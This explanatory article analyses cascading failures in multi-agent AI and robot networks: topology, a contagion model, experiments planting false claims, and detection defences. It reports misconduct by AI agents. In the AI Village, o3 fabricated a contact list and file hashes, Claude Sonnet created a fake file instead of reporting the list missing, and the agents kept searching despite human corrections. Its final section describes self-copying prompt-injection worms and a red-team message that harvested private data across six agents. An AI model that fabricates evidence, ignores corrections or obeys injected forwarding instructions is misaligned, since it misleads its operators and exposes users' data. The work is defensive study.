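# Scenario Analysis of Cascading Failures in Networks of AI Agents and Robots

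## Networks of AI agents, cascades and planning scenarios

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning a step, taking it through software tools or a physical body, and observing the result. A network of agents includes these systems, the people and shared equipment around them, and the links through which one can affect another. A cascade is a series of failures in which a fault in one part makes other parts fail, and those make still more fail. Analysts use scenario analysis to look for cascades before they happen. They write out, step by step, how a harmful outcome could come about, then check whether the steps are plausible.

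Cascading failures were a concern long before AI agents, with power blackouts and stock-market flash crashes as the usual examples. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a paper on failures in language-model pipelines, cites work by Motter and Lai from 2002 on how local disruptions spread through connected structures. For AI agents, the survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) set the framework by sorting failures according to the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may still get in each other's way (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents that ought to compete may cooperate instead (collusion). The survey also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of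 commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weaknesses in security. Cascades belong mostly under network effects, where a small change in a few agents or connections can produce a large change in the behaviour of the whole network.

### Agents and the links between them

Most of the agents that companies now deploy run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into three parts: the model, which does the planning; a "harness", which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in; and a "scaffold", which adds tools, memory and access to other services. The loop of acting and receiving results matters for cascades because an agent can act on a wrong answer and then continue from the situation it has changed, whereas a program that answers one question and stops can give only one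 wrong answer. Self-driving cars and delivery robots run the same kind of loop, though they are not chatbots.

Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another. These channels include messages, shared files and memory, and shared tools. One agent can write a note that another reads a week later, or flood a booking system with requests and slow it for everyone else. Markets link agents through prices. Hammond and colleagues describe two simple pricing bots on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices in 2011, without exchanging messages, until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Robots are also linked through their physical surroundings, since one that stops in a doorway affects every robot behind it.

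*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, distinguishes direct interaction, in which agents communicate or observe one another, from indirect interaction, in which they react to changes in a common environment. Indirect links are easier to miss because nobody has to build them. In talks with companies, Reid and colleagues found that by mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across departments. Yet agents working for different members of staff could already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, so an organisation can have a network of agents without having decided to build one.

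### Chain, star and mesh

Suppose four robots deliver medicines around a hospital campus. A dispatcher agent assigns the jobs, and a human supervisor watches the dispatcher's screen and can call any robot back. One robot mistakes a wet patch on the footbridge for a hole and wrongly reports that the footbridge is closed. How far the false report spreads and who notices it depend on the network's topology, which is the pattern of links between the robots, the dispatcher and the supervisor.

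In a chain, each robot passes parcels and notes to the next in line, and the last one reports to the dispatcher. The false report takes four steps to reach the dispatcher, and the supervisor hears about it last. Any robot on the way could catch the error, or make it worse by rewording "closed" as "collapsed".

In a star network, every robot communicates only with the dispatcher, which is the hub. The report reaches the dispatcher in one step and can reach the whole fleet as a change of route in one more. A single bad judgement by the dispatcher therefore misdirects every robot, which a single good check at the hub would prevent.

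In a mesh, all five are directly connected, which takes ten links instead of the four needed in a chain or star. The report reaches everyone at once. If another robot has just crossed the footbridge, it can contradict the claim. If the others merely repeat it, the dispatcher receives the same error from four sources, which looks like four independent observations. The supervisor sees only the dispatcher's screen and so misses most of the messages.

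Real systems mix these shapes. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists four: layered, centralised, decentralised, and a shared message pool, in which agents post to and read from a common board. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) experimentally compared a chain of 12 agents, a star of four agents whose answers went to a judge, and a mesh of four agents that deliberated and then voted. Across 100 trials, shape had a strongly significant effect on how much errors grew.

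The mathematics behind that comparison depends on whether a signal can return to its sender. The formula adds up every pass of a signal, giving each pass 0.9 times the weight of the one before. In a chain nothing returns, and the measure of accumulated influence (the spectral radius) stays at 1. In a star or a mesh the signal can circulate indefinitely, and the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … comes to 10. The experiment is weaker evidence than the formula makes it look, because the networks differed in more than shape. The chain had three times as many agents as the mesh, and only the star had a judge.

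The topology of a network also changes, and a diagram of its links can be out of date within weeks. Hammond and colleagues expect networks to become larger, faster and more densely connected as AI systems take over roles from people, and they point out that agents may come to deal with other AI systems in preference to humans.

### Cascades, common causes and emergent failures

People often use "cascade" for any failure that hits many agents at once. Three different things hide under the word.

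In a true cascade, one part's failure causes the next. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name in the shared folder instead of reporting that the list was missing. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

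A common-cause failure looks like a cascade from outside, but the parts fail together because they depend on the same thing, not because one failure causes another. Aircraft and other safety-critical systems often use a self-checking pair: two identical processors make the same calculation, and a checker shuts the pair down if the results differ. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems?*, showed that if the component that feeds the processors sends the same bad input to both, they produce the same wrong answer and the checker lets it through. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the equivalent among AI agents monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.

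In an emergent failure, no individual part is faulty. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another to follow the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Either rule works well if everyone on the road follows it. When the two copies shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so these rates mean little for current ones, but even a far better driver would need some way to find out which rule the other car follows.

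The three kinds of failure differ in whether repairing one part beforehand would have prevented them. If o3 had not made up the list, the other agents would have had nothing to search for, so that failure was a cascade. Repairing one processor in Rushby's pair changes nothing, because the bad input still reaches both, so that failure comes from a shared flaw. Neither driver has a fault to repair, so their failure is emergent. Cutting links or checking what passes along them can stop a cascade but does nothing about a shared flaw, which calls for variety in models and suppliers. An emergent failure calls for a rule that covers the agents jointly.

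These distinctions are less clear in actual incidents. Reid and colleagues note that agents sharing a base model tend to share blind spots, so they are less able to correct an error that one of them passes on. A common cause can therefore make a cascade more likely.

### Why testing agents one by one cannot settle the matter

Testing each agent thoroughly and connecting only those that pass is not enough because, as Reid and colleagues write, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The reason predates language models. Darius and colleagues take it from Rushby, a computer scientist who works on safety-critical systems such as aircraft electronics. Safe components can produce unsafe behaviour in two ways.

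A cascade can arise from an unexpected interaction along a path that nobody had counted as a link. The hospital's robots may share a lift with another contractor's cleaning machines. The two fleets are unconnected on paper and each passed its tests in an empty corridor, but together they can block the lift for an hour.

The other route is unexpected behaviour along a known link. The robots are supposed to send status reports to the dispatcher. One day a robot reports a parcel as "returned", meaning that the robot is back at its base. The channel works as designed, but the dispatcher takes the report to mean that the ward refused the medicine and cancels the order. Language-model agents have especially many ways to fail like this, because a free-text channel can carry almost any message.

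Engineers can reason from parts to wholes by proving that component A behaves properly as long as its surroundings meet some condition, then proving that component B meets that condition as long as A behaves properly. For example, the robots might report their positions accurately as long as no more than two of them are on the footbridge, where crowding makes their sensors interfere. The dispatcher might send no more than two as long as the position reports are accurate. Both components pass their tests, and under certain technical conditions the pair is safe. But each result depends on the other, so a single bad position report can invalidate both. Rushby also observes that components designed in ignorance of each other fit together this way only through luck or unusual foresight. That is why the US aviation regulator certifies whole aircraft and engines rather than their components.

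Aircraft builders deal with unplanned paths by partitioning, which isolates programs that share a computer so that each runs as if it had the machine to itself. Partitioning is a strong defence, but Rushby is clear that it can't ensure safety alone, because the planned interactions must also be correct. It also can't be applied to a hospital corridor in quite the same way.

Experiments with language models provide some direct evidence as well. Darius and colleagues cite work by Erisken and colleagues in which the behaviour of a group of models did not follow from any linear combination of the models' individual results. Testing agents individually is still useful because fewer faulty agents means fewer seeds, the first local faults or false claims from which a cascade may start. Testing the assembled network is the better check, but Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible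 states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that the same starting point does not always lead to the same result. Testers therefore have to choose which situations to try.

### Losing control, locally and across a network

The situations that deserve scenario analysis are mostly those that people could no longer put right. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, it always makes sense to ask who has control and at what level. A supervisor who cannot steer a stuck robot has lost control of that robot, but may still be able to switch off the fleet and send the medicines by hand.

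Local loss of control is a state in which the people responsible for one agent or group of agents cannot correct or stop it in time. Timing matters because a recall order is of little use if it reaches the robots after they have jammed the ambulance entrance. Network-wide loss of control is the same state across much of a network, including parts whose own operators made no mistake. If the jam leads a routing agent to send ambulances to two other hospitals, and the agents that allocate beds there start cancelling operations faster than staff can reinstate them, those hospitals have lost control through no error of their own.

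Much writing on loss of control concerns a highly capable AI that escapes or overrides human oversight, but Chin and colleagues argue that disruption by much weaker systems can be enough to cause it. Loss of control comes in degrees, and the chance of recovery depends partly on whether one organisation governs all the agents, several govern them under common rules, or nobody governs the whole network.

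### What a scenario is, and what it is not

A scenario is a causal account of how a harmful outcome could come about, written for planning rather than as a prediction. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* opens with a short one, the "Great Agentic Cascade of July 2028". A minor bug disables a major internet provider. Companies' agents start up servers at other cloud firms, whose agents treat the flood of requests as a possible attack and lock out new customers. Companies with their own servers switch to them, electricity demand jumps, and agents at power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Millions of cloud-connected cars pull over, and ambulances and fire engines get stuck among them. Meanwhile, small investors' trading agents chase swings in share prices until the authorities close the markets.

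The article openly presents this scenario as fiction, and the July 2028 date is part of the setting. It therefore can't be scored like a forecast, which would give a probability and a deadline. However, people can examine its causal claims one at a time. For example, an engineer could test this week whether a cloud company's defences would mistake customers fleeing an outage for attackers. The claim about electricity seems weaker. Servers that start up in company basements replace work that has stopped elsewhere, so total demand need not rise much, although it could jump in places where the local grid has no spare capacity.

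A list of risks leaves out the connections between them. Under ISO 31000, the international risk management standard that Reid and colleagues follow, an organisation first identifies what could happen and then analyses how likely and how serious each item is. A cloud outage, a blackout, stranded vehicles and a market crash would each get a separate row, probably with different people in charge. A scenario describes how one of these events leads to another. It can also reveal risks missing from the list, which is how Darius and colleagues used their two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare.

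A vivid story can mislead readers because each added detail makes it easier to picture, even though the exact sequence becomes less probable. If five steps each had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the full sequence would have about a 33 percent chance of happening. Most steps in the July 2028 story look less than 80 percent likely.

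## How an error passes from agent to agent

In several steps of the July 2028 story, one agent acts on something false or misleading that it received from another. The likelihood of such a step depends on how readily agents adopt each other's mistakes and how often they later drop them. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) modeled these two tendencies mathematically as a contagion, then planted false claims in teams of language-model agents to see how far the claims would spread.

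### The spreading model

In the model, the error that spreads is a single false claim small enough to check by itself, such as "The footbridge is closed." Some of these claims contradict the facts. Others contradict the material the agent was given or have no support in it, as when a robot says an order includes an instruction that it doesn't.

An agent has adopted the claim once its output states the claim or depends on it. The hospital's dispatcher adopts the claim that the footbridge is closed if it sends every robot the long way round, even without repeating it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

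Xie and colleagues record the links in a matrix, A, a table with one row and one column per agent. The entry aᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, is 1 if agent i reads what agent j writes before taking its own turn, and 0 otherwise. Links therefore have a direction. For example, a robot may read the dispatcher's orders even if the dispatcher never reads the robot's notes.

The probability that agent i holds the claim in round t is sᵢ(t). Two rates determine how this probability changes. The adoption rate, β, is the probability per round that an agent adopts the claim from one linked agent that holds it. The recovery rate, δ, is the probability per round that an agent holding the claim drops it, whether because it checked the claim, corrected itself or forgot.

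An agent that already holds the claim keeps it with probability 1 − δ. An agent that doesn't hold it may catch it from any agent it reads. Agent j passes the claim on with probability β × sⱼ(t), so it fails to do so with probability 1 − β × sⱼ(t). Multiplying these failures together gives the probability that nobody passes the claim on, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability that at least one agent does. The full rule is:

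sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

The sign ∏ⱼ means "multiply over all agents j". With β = 0.2, an agent that reads one other agent that certainly holds the claim has a 20 percent chance of adopting it in that round. If it reads four such agents, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent.

That second figure assumes that the four attempts are independent, which is easy to doubt. An agent with a good reason to reject the first copy will probably reject the other three for the same reason. An agent inclined to follow the majority may ignore one agent but give in to four. Agents built on the same model may also all find the same falsehood plausible.

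Averaging sᵢ(t) over all agents gives the coverage, S(t), the expected share of agents holding the claim. Xie and colleagues call it a false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen level for several rounds.

### When a small error grows

At the start of an outbreak hardly anyone holds the claim, and the rule becomes much simpler. The chance of catching it is then roughly β times the sum of the probabilities of the agents one reads. Every round multiplies the whole list of probabilities by the same matrix, (1 − δ)I + βA, where I is the matrix that leaves each number as it is. Repeated multiplication of this sort soon settles into growth or decline by a constant factor per round. The factor is 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A. It exceeds 1, and the error grows, exactly when

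βρ(A) > δ.

The spectral radius measures how much a pattern of links multiplies whatever passes through it. Suppose agents hold counters instead of claims, and in each round every agent sends a full copy of its pile along each outgoing link and keeps nothing. The spectral radius is then the average factor by which the total number of counters grows per round in the long run.

In a ring where every agent links both ways with its two neighbours, the total doubles each round, so the radius is 2. In a full mesh of ten agents, each agent sends to nine others, so the radius is 9. In a star with one hub and nine workers, one counter at the hub becomes nine, one with each worker. In the next round each worker sends its counter back to the hub, and the total stays at nine. The total therefore runs 1, 9, 9, 81, 81. It grows ninefold every two rounds, or threefold per round on average, so the radius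 is 3.

In an example with ten agents, the adoption rate is 0.2 and the recovery rate is 0.5, so an agent drops a false claim after two rounds on average.

| Network of ten agents | Spectral radius | β × radius | Growth factor per round | Early course of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way ring | 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Dies out |
| Two-way star | 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Grows |
| Full mesh | 9 | 1.8 | 2.3 | Grows fast |

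The three cases use identical agents and differ only in the links between them, so the links determine whether the same mistake fades or persists.

The condition covers only the start of an outbreak. Under the full rule, coverage in the mesh settles at about 57 percent, since agents keep dropping the claim and catching it again. Coverage in the star settles at only about 9 percent. Nine percent of ten agents is less than one agent, so in a real star of this size the claim would often vanish by chance, even though the model predicts that the error will grow. The model uses averages, which are unreliable for small teams close to the threshold.

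### The one-way chain

In a chain where each agent reads only the one before it, the counters move down the line and drop off the end. After ten rounds none are left, so the spectral radius is 0. The same is true of any network without loops, however many links it has. (The radius of 1 that *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* gives a chain belongs to a different matrix, which adds up all passes of a signal and includes its starting point.)

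With a radius of 0, βρ(A) can never exceed δ, so the condition classes every one-way chain as safe. This is right in the narrow sense that the claim eventually disappears. No agent can pass it back to the first agent, so once the first agent drops it, it can't return there, and the same eventually happens at each later agent in turn. But the claim may reach the last agent before it disappears, and in a pipeline the last agent usually delivers the finished product.

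For a chain, a more useful measure is the probability that the claim crosses a given link before the sender drops it, which in this model is β / (1 − (1 − β)(1 − δ)). With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, this is one third, so a claim crosses all nine links of a ten-agent chain about once in 20,000 attempts. With β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, it crosses all nine more than 99 percent of the time. The threshold condition predicts that the error will die out in both cases.

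The second pair of values comes from experiments by Xie and colleagues. To calibrate the model, they built networks of five agents, planted a random codeword with one agent, and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials per topology. In the chain topology, all the links listed in their appendix point forward, so the spectral radius is exactly 0, yet coverage reached 92 percent. This result is a counterexample to using the condition as a safety test. Xie and colleagues themselves call the ratio βρ(A)/δ a heuristic for early analysis and warn against treating it as a guarantee for deployed systems.

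*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) partly fixes this problem with a monitor that looks for cascades while the agents are running. The monitor estimates how well each agent's activity predicts what another agent does next, through messages, shared memory, tools and task execution, and collects the estimates in a directed matrix. It then computes the matrix's singular values instead of its spectral radius. The largest singular value measures how strongly a single round can amplify influence, whether or not that influence returns to its source. For a one-way chain with links of strength 1, the largest singular value is 1, while the spectral radius is 0.

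The monitor also searches for a route through the network whose weakest link is strong compared with links in general. Venkatesh and colleagues report that the monitor detected cascades earlier and more accurately than content filters, language-model judges and other graph-based detectors, while adding less than 1 percent to running time.

### What the measured rates can and cannot tell an analyst

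In the calibration runs, the adoption rate β was 0.92 in the one-way chain, 0.85 in a chain with some two-way links, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh. β would have been about the same in every topology if it measured only how readily an agent accepts what it is told, so it evidently also depends on how much else the agent is reading and when its turn comes. An analyst therefore can't simply apply a β measured in a chain to a mesh.

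There was almost no recovery, with a fitted δ of 0.025 or less in all four networks. At such low values, any network that contains a loop easily passes the threshold, so the fine comparison between ring and star in the worked example is no longer useful. Part of the reason may be that the codeword was meaningless, which gave agents no grounds to object to it. But when Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of attacks with meaningful false claims, δ was again 0.02 or less in all six frameworks.

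The fitted curves follow the data closely, but this is weaker support than it looks because each curve was fitted to only four points using two adjustable parameters. The fitting procedure also starts every agent at the same average probability, taken from the first observed round, so it tests the total number of agents affected, not which agents passed the claim to which others.

### Six frameworks, one seed

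The more informative experiments used six frameworks that developers build with. LangChain and MetaGPT served as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes. Xie and colleagues placed a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's basic instructions and tracked how many agents came to rely on it.

In five of the six frameworks, the error reached every agent in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, it reached 89 percent of agents on average, with wide variation between runs. The timing depended on the network's shape. The share of agents affected rose stepwise in the chains, jumped in the stars as soon as the hub adopted the notice, and was nearly complete within three steps in the meshes. Several teams included an agent assigned to review the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

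These figures describe what happens after an agent receives a false claim from a source it has good reason to trust. Developers use basic instructions to give an agent information it is supposed to accept, so the first agent had little reason to doubt the claim. The experiment did not measure how often such errors arise by themselves.

A second set of tests used ordinary messages, and here presentation made an enormous difference. A false claim inserted plainly rarely ended up in the finished work, although in the worst combination, MetaGPT on mathematics problems, it did so in 47 percent of runs. The same kind of claim in a trustworthy-looking disguise succeeded in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five of the frameworks. So β depends on the claim as well as on the network. (A hostile instruction can go further and tell each agent to copy it onward, which no longer requires anyone to believe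 anything.)

CrewAI was the exception, with success rates between 32 and 52 percent for disguised claims. LangGraph, which also has a star layout, had rates of 98 percent or above. Systems with the same layout can evidently behave quite differently, depending on how their software controls what each agent reads and when.

### Correcting an error late

An error becomes harder to remove as agents build on it. Once a design includes a false claim about a data source, agents write code to fit the design and then tests to fit the code. A correction made after that contradicts the design, the code and the tests, which all agree with one another.

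Xie and colleagues corrected the error at different steps and counted the rounds of polluted work that had accumulated by then. The count was 1.0 for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This rise is expected because a later correction comes after more work. The count doesn't measure whether agents resist the correction when it comes. A delay might do little harm if the agents then readily fixed the polluted work. Evidence from the AI Village, outside the laboratory, suggests that they may not.

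### The hub as filter and as broadcaster

In a star network, an error spreads much further from the hub than from a worker. Xie and colleagues placed the same seed error with either the hub or a worker in the two four-agent star frameworks. The infection rate was 100 percent in both frameworks when the error started at the hub, but only 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph when it started with a worker.

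This gap is much larger than the model predicts. If β is the same in both directions, a seed at the hub of a four-agent star has about 1.7 times the long-run effect of a seed at a worker, but the measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. If the worker figures are read as shares of agents, they are below 25 percent, the share that a single infected agent makes up in a team of four. In many runs, then, the seeded worker itself can't have used the claim. LangGraph's supervisor chooses which worker acts next, and a worker that never gets a turn can't pass the claim on.

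*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) at first appears to show the opposite, that the central agent protects the team. It compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team design, holding the tools, prompts and computing budget constant. In the "independent" design, several agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the "centralised" design, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results.

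The study's best-known numbers are error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. Neither factor can be a multiple of the share of tasks that single agents failed, because that share was 53 percent and even a fourfold increase would exceed 100 percent.

Kim and colleagues define the factors as "how much extra computational work arises from inter-agent coordination failures", which they estimate from the text the agents produce while working. Their other error figures are much smaller.

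| Measure, relative to a single agent | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work attributed to coordination failures | 17.2 times | 4.4 times |
| Failed tasks, calculated from average success rates | 1.18 times | 1.01 times |
| Factual errors | 4.6 percent more | Fewer (22.7 percent on average across designs with checking) |

The coordinator does better in all three rows, so the direction of the result seems sound. But independent agents never exchange messages, and Kim and colleagues report coordination failures among them in 0 percent of cases. The factor of 17.2 in the first row therefore can't describe a false claim passing from one agent to the next. It seems better to read it as a measure of duplicated and uncorrected effort.

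The factor also explained little about performance. Its direct effect was indistinguishable from zero in a statistical model that included efficiency, overhead and other properties of the teams. The factor has only five values, one for each design, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other differences between the designs. A scenario that used 17.2 as a multiplier for spreading errors would be badly wrong.

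The more useful evidence is that the coordinator caught some omissions and contradictions. Single agents lost track of an earlier fact or constraint in 16 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for centralised teams. Contradictions fell from 12–19 percent to 9 percent. Independent agents showed no such improvement. The models in the main study are now at least a generation old, and the pattern had begun to change when Kim and colleagues added newer ones. On a web-browsing test, independent agents still did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2, but slightly better with two Gemini 3 models.

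The two studies are compatible once we account for where the errors began. Most of the mistakes that Kim and colleagues counted arose during the work, where a coordinator could catch them before they reached the result. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, the damaging errors were planted in the coordinator itself, and nothing was in place to check it. When Xie and colleagues planted errors in workers, their results agreed quite well with those of Kim and colleagues.

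In the model, a hub needs two adoption rates, one for what it accepts from workers and one for what they accept from it. In a star of ten agents, for example, workers might adopt the hub's claims with probability 0.8 while the hub adopts theirs with probability 0.05. The quantity to compare with δ is then √(9 × 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.6, the same as for the earlier star, where both rates were 0.2. That value doesn't show how much the spread now depends on where the error starts. A seed at the hub reaches 7.2 workers on average in the first round, up from 1.8 in the earlier star, while a seed at a worker has only a 5 percent chance of reaching the hub.

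The hub is still a substantial risk even though it filters well. If each of LangGraph's four agents were equally likely to be the source of an error, the hub would start a quarter of the errors but account for about 77 percent of the resulting infection, based on the measured rates. In CrewAI, the hub's share of the infection would be about 68 percent. A real hub might make fewer mistakes than its workers, or it might make more because it has to summarise everyone's work.

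The evidence for putting the strongest model at the centre is poor. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web-browsing test, a weak coordinator with strong workers did slightly better than the reverse in all three model families. Good workers leave fewer errors to catch, and an independent check on what the coordinator sends out may help more than a stronger coordinator.

### Tracking where each claim came from

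Xie and colleagues also built a defence that inspects messages without changing the links between agents. Their program intercepts each message and splits it into individual claims. It tracks how claims derive from one another and records who introduced each one, what supports it and whether anybody has confirmed it.

The program accepts a new claim that follows from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the program returns it to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. It treats all other claims as uncertain, and the operator can choose how thoroughly to check them. The fast mode labels uncertain claims and lets them pass, the balanced mode fully checks those that come from hubs, and the strict mode fully checks them all. If an agent keeps resubmitting a contradicted claim, the program eventually removes it so that the work can continue.

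Xie and colleagues tested the program on one framework of each shape. The fast mode kept the final product free of the false claim in 89 percent of runs, the balanced mode in 93 percent and the strict mode in 94 percent. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, the figure was 32 percent. Two rival defences reached 76 and 79 percent, but mostly by making the product unusable. They delivered a usable product without the false claim in only 16 and 11 percent of runs.

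The figure of "at least 89 percent" is an average for the weakest mode, and some cases were worse. With LangGraph and one type of disguised claim, the fast mode succeeded in only 58 percent of runs. Checking the hub's claims raised this to 86 percent, and checking every agent's claims brought no further gain, as one would expect in a network where nearly everything dangerous passes through the hub.

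Protection takes time and computing. In the table below, the first column of figures covers all runs, while the token and time figures are averages over only the runs that ended with a clean, usable result. A token is a fragment of text, roughly a short word, and is the usual unit for measuring what a language model reads and writes.

| Defence | Runs free of final infection | Tokens per usable result | Time per usable result |
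|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Fast mode | 89% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Strict mode | 94% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

Switching from balanced to strict nearly doubles the tokens for one more percentage point. Switching from self-review to the fast mode appears to be a better use of tokens. An extra minute or two doesn't matter for a report due tomorrow, but it is far too long for robots approaching the same doorway.

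Detecting errors without blocking them barely helped. When Xie and colleagues left the checks running but disabled the ability to hold back and return messages, 3 percent of runs stayed clean, compared with 2 percent with no protection. The checks still used nearly 35,000 tokens.

The spreading model, fitted to the protected networks, gives less reassuring results than the success rates. In LangGraph, the fast mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.07, and final coverage fell from 80 to 18 percent. But βρ(A) still exceeded δ by 0.12. Taken at face value, this means the claim was still growing by 12 percent per round and would have doubled about every six rounds if the runs had not ended first. The exact figure is not very reliable, because with so few infected agents the fit provides little information about recovery. Even so, a defence that slows an error down is good enough for a short job but may not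 be for a network that runs for months.

The checks also need a reliable reference. Xie and colleagues supplied a knowledge base they had built, which suited questions with known answers. No such reference exists for the current state of a hospital footbridge, so somebody has to go and inspect it.

### A false belief outside the laboratory

Xie and colleagues planted the falsehoods whose spread they measured, but the invented list of 93 contacts in the AI Village arose without anyone planting it. The agents were trying to attract 100 people to a live reading of a story they had written when o3 began referring to the list. By then o3 had also made up a budget and a telephone, according to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the project. The other agents tended to accept such statements as true and write them into their memories.

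The Village ran for two hours a day at the time, so the four-day search took up more than eight hours of each agent's working time. The spread corresponds to a β close to 1 in the model. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky attributes it to sycophantic agreement, language models' habit of going along with what others tell them.

The agents' failure to recover is harder to explain by politeness, because the humans in the chat were telling them the truth. AI Digest's project timeline records a message from day 63 explaining that one agent had probably imagined the list and that all of them had then recorded it, but the agents kept searching. An agent receives a correction in the chat once but rereads its stored notes repeatedly. Each memory file was in effect another node in the network with a recovery rate of zero, and it could reinfect its agent after every correction.

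Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how notes can pass an error from one agent to the next. During a session, an agent can check a doubtful statement against the log of what it did. Afterwards it keeps only a summary, and later a summary of that summary. The conclusion is preserved without its evidence, so the next reader cannot tell whether the conclusion was a finding or a guess.

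Meanwhile the agents were producing apparent evidence for the false belief. o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A computer calculates a hash from a file's contents, so nobody can have one for a file that doesn't exist, but to the other agents the hashes must have looked like proof. Claude Opus 4 later tried to reconstruct the list from its own mailbox and came up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk, and Claude Sonnet added three venues. The agents now had a contact list, which can't have made it easier to see that the original had never existed.

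Useful information didn't spread nearly as well. Gemini emailed all the other agents a picture it had made for the story, and they ignored it. AI Digest says it doesn't know why some things stay in the agents' collective memory and others don't. A single β for a whole network therefore averages over claims that may spread easily and claims that may hardly spread at all.

Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs", meaning they show that something can happen but not how often. The Village had one copy of each model, each with its own accumulated memories, and a second run might have gone quite differently. The models have also changed, and by the end of 2025 GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's tendency to invent resources. AI Digest removed o3 after months of it repeatedly spreading false information. Removing it reduces the number of false claims introduced but doesn't change how readily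 the remaining agents believe one another.

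## How instructions and goals copy themselves through a network

A false claim such as "The footbridge is closed" spreads when agents use it in their ordinary work, so it reaches only the reports and plans that depend on it. A self-copying instruction also includes a command to forward it, and an agent that obeys can send it to agents it has never dealt with before.

This weakens the spreading model's assumption that the table of links is fixed. An instruction that makes its host look up new recipients adds links as it spreads. A one-way chain then offers little protection, because the last agent may be able to write to the first.

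Self-copying instructions have been demonstrated since at least 2024. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of agent networks, lists two demonstrations from that year, Prompt Infection and Agent Smith. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that both relied on shared memory that stored incoming material word for word, so the software did the copying and no agent had to be persuaded to copy anything. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026, first released as *ClawWorm*) reports an attack that succeeded in 63 percent of attempts on an isolated copy of a popular agent platform and spread for up to five hops from agent to agent. Full sandboxing stopped the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations examined in the study had it switched on.

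### Arrival, adoption, storage and onward transmission

To spread, an instruction or goal must first reach an agent, perhaps in a message, a shared file or a forum post. The agent must then adopt it, treating it as something to act on rather than just read, and store it so that it outlasts the session. Later, the agent rereads its notes and passes it on.

Blocking any one of these steps stops that agent from spreading the content. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared infected agents by where they had saved the content. Most had saved it in their standing instructions, which the software loads at every start, and these agents infected the next agent in 55 percent of encounters. Agents that had saved it in an ordinary file did so in 17 percent, mainly because they never raised the subject again. An agent that can't edit its own standing instructions should therefore spread the content much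 less.

These percentages also give a rough threshold for spread. If each encounter passes the content on with probability p, the number of infected agents grows when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. That takes at least two encounters at 55 percent and six at 17 percent.

### One message on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks by the company's own testers on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human and ran on a model from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 families. A timer activated the agents every few minutes to post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods or arrange meetings. By the time of the tests, the agents had weeks of shared history.

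The testers sent one agent a message that asked for private data and included an instruction to forward the message. The agent complied and picked the next recipient from the directory. The message passed through all six agents in the test group, collecting private data from each, then returned to the first and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. The agents made over 100 calls to language models, at the expense of the people they worked for, and stopped only when they reached the platform's action limits.

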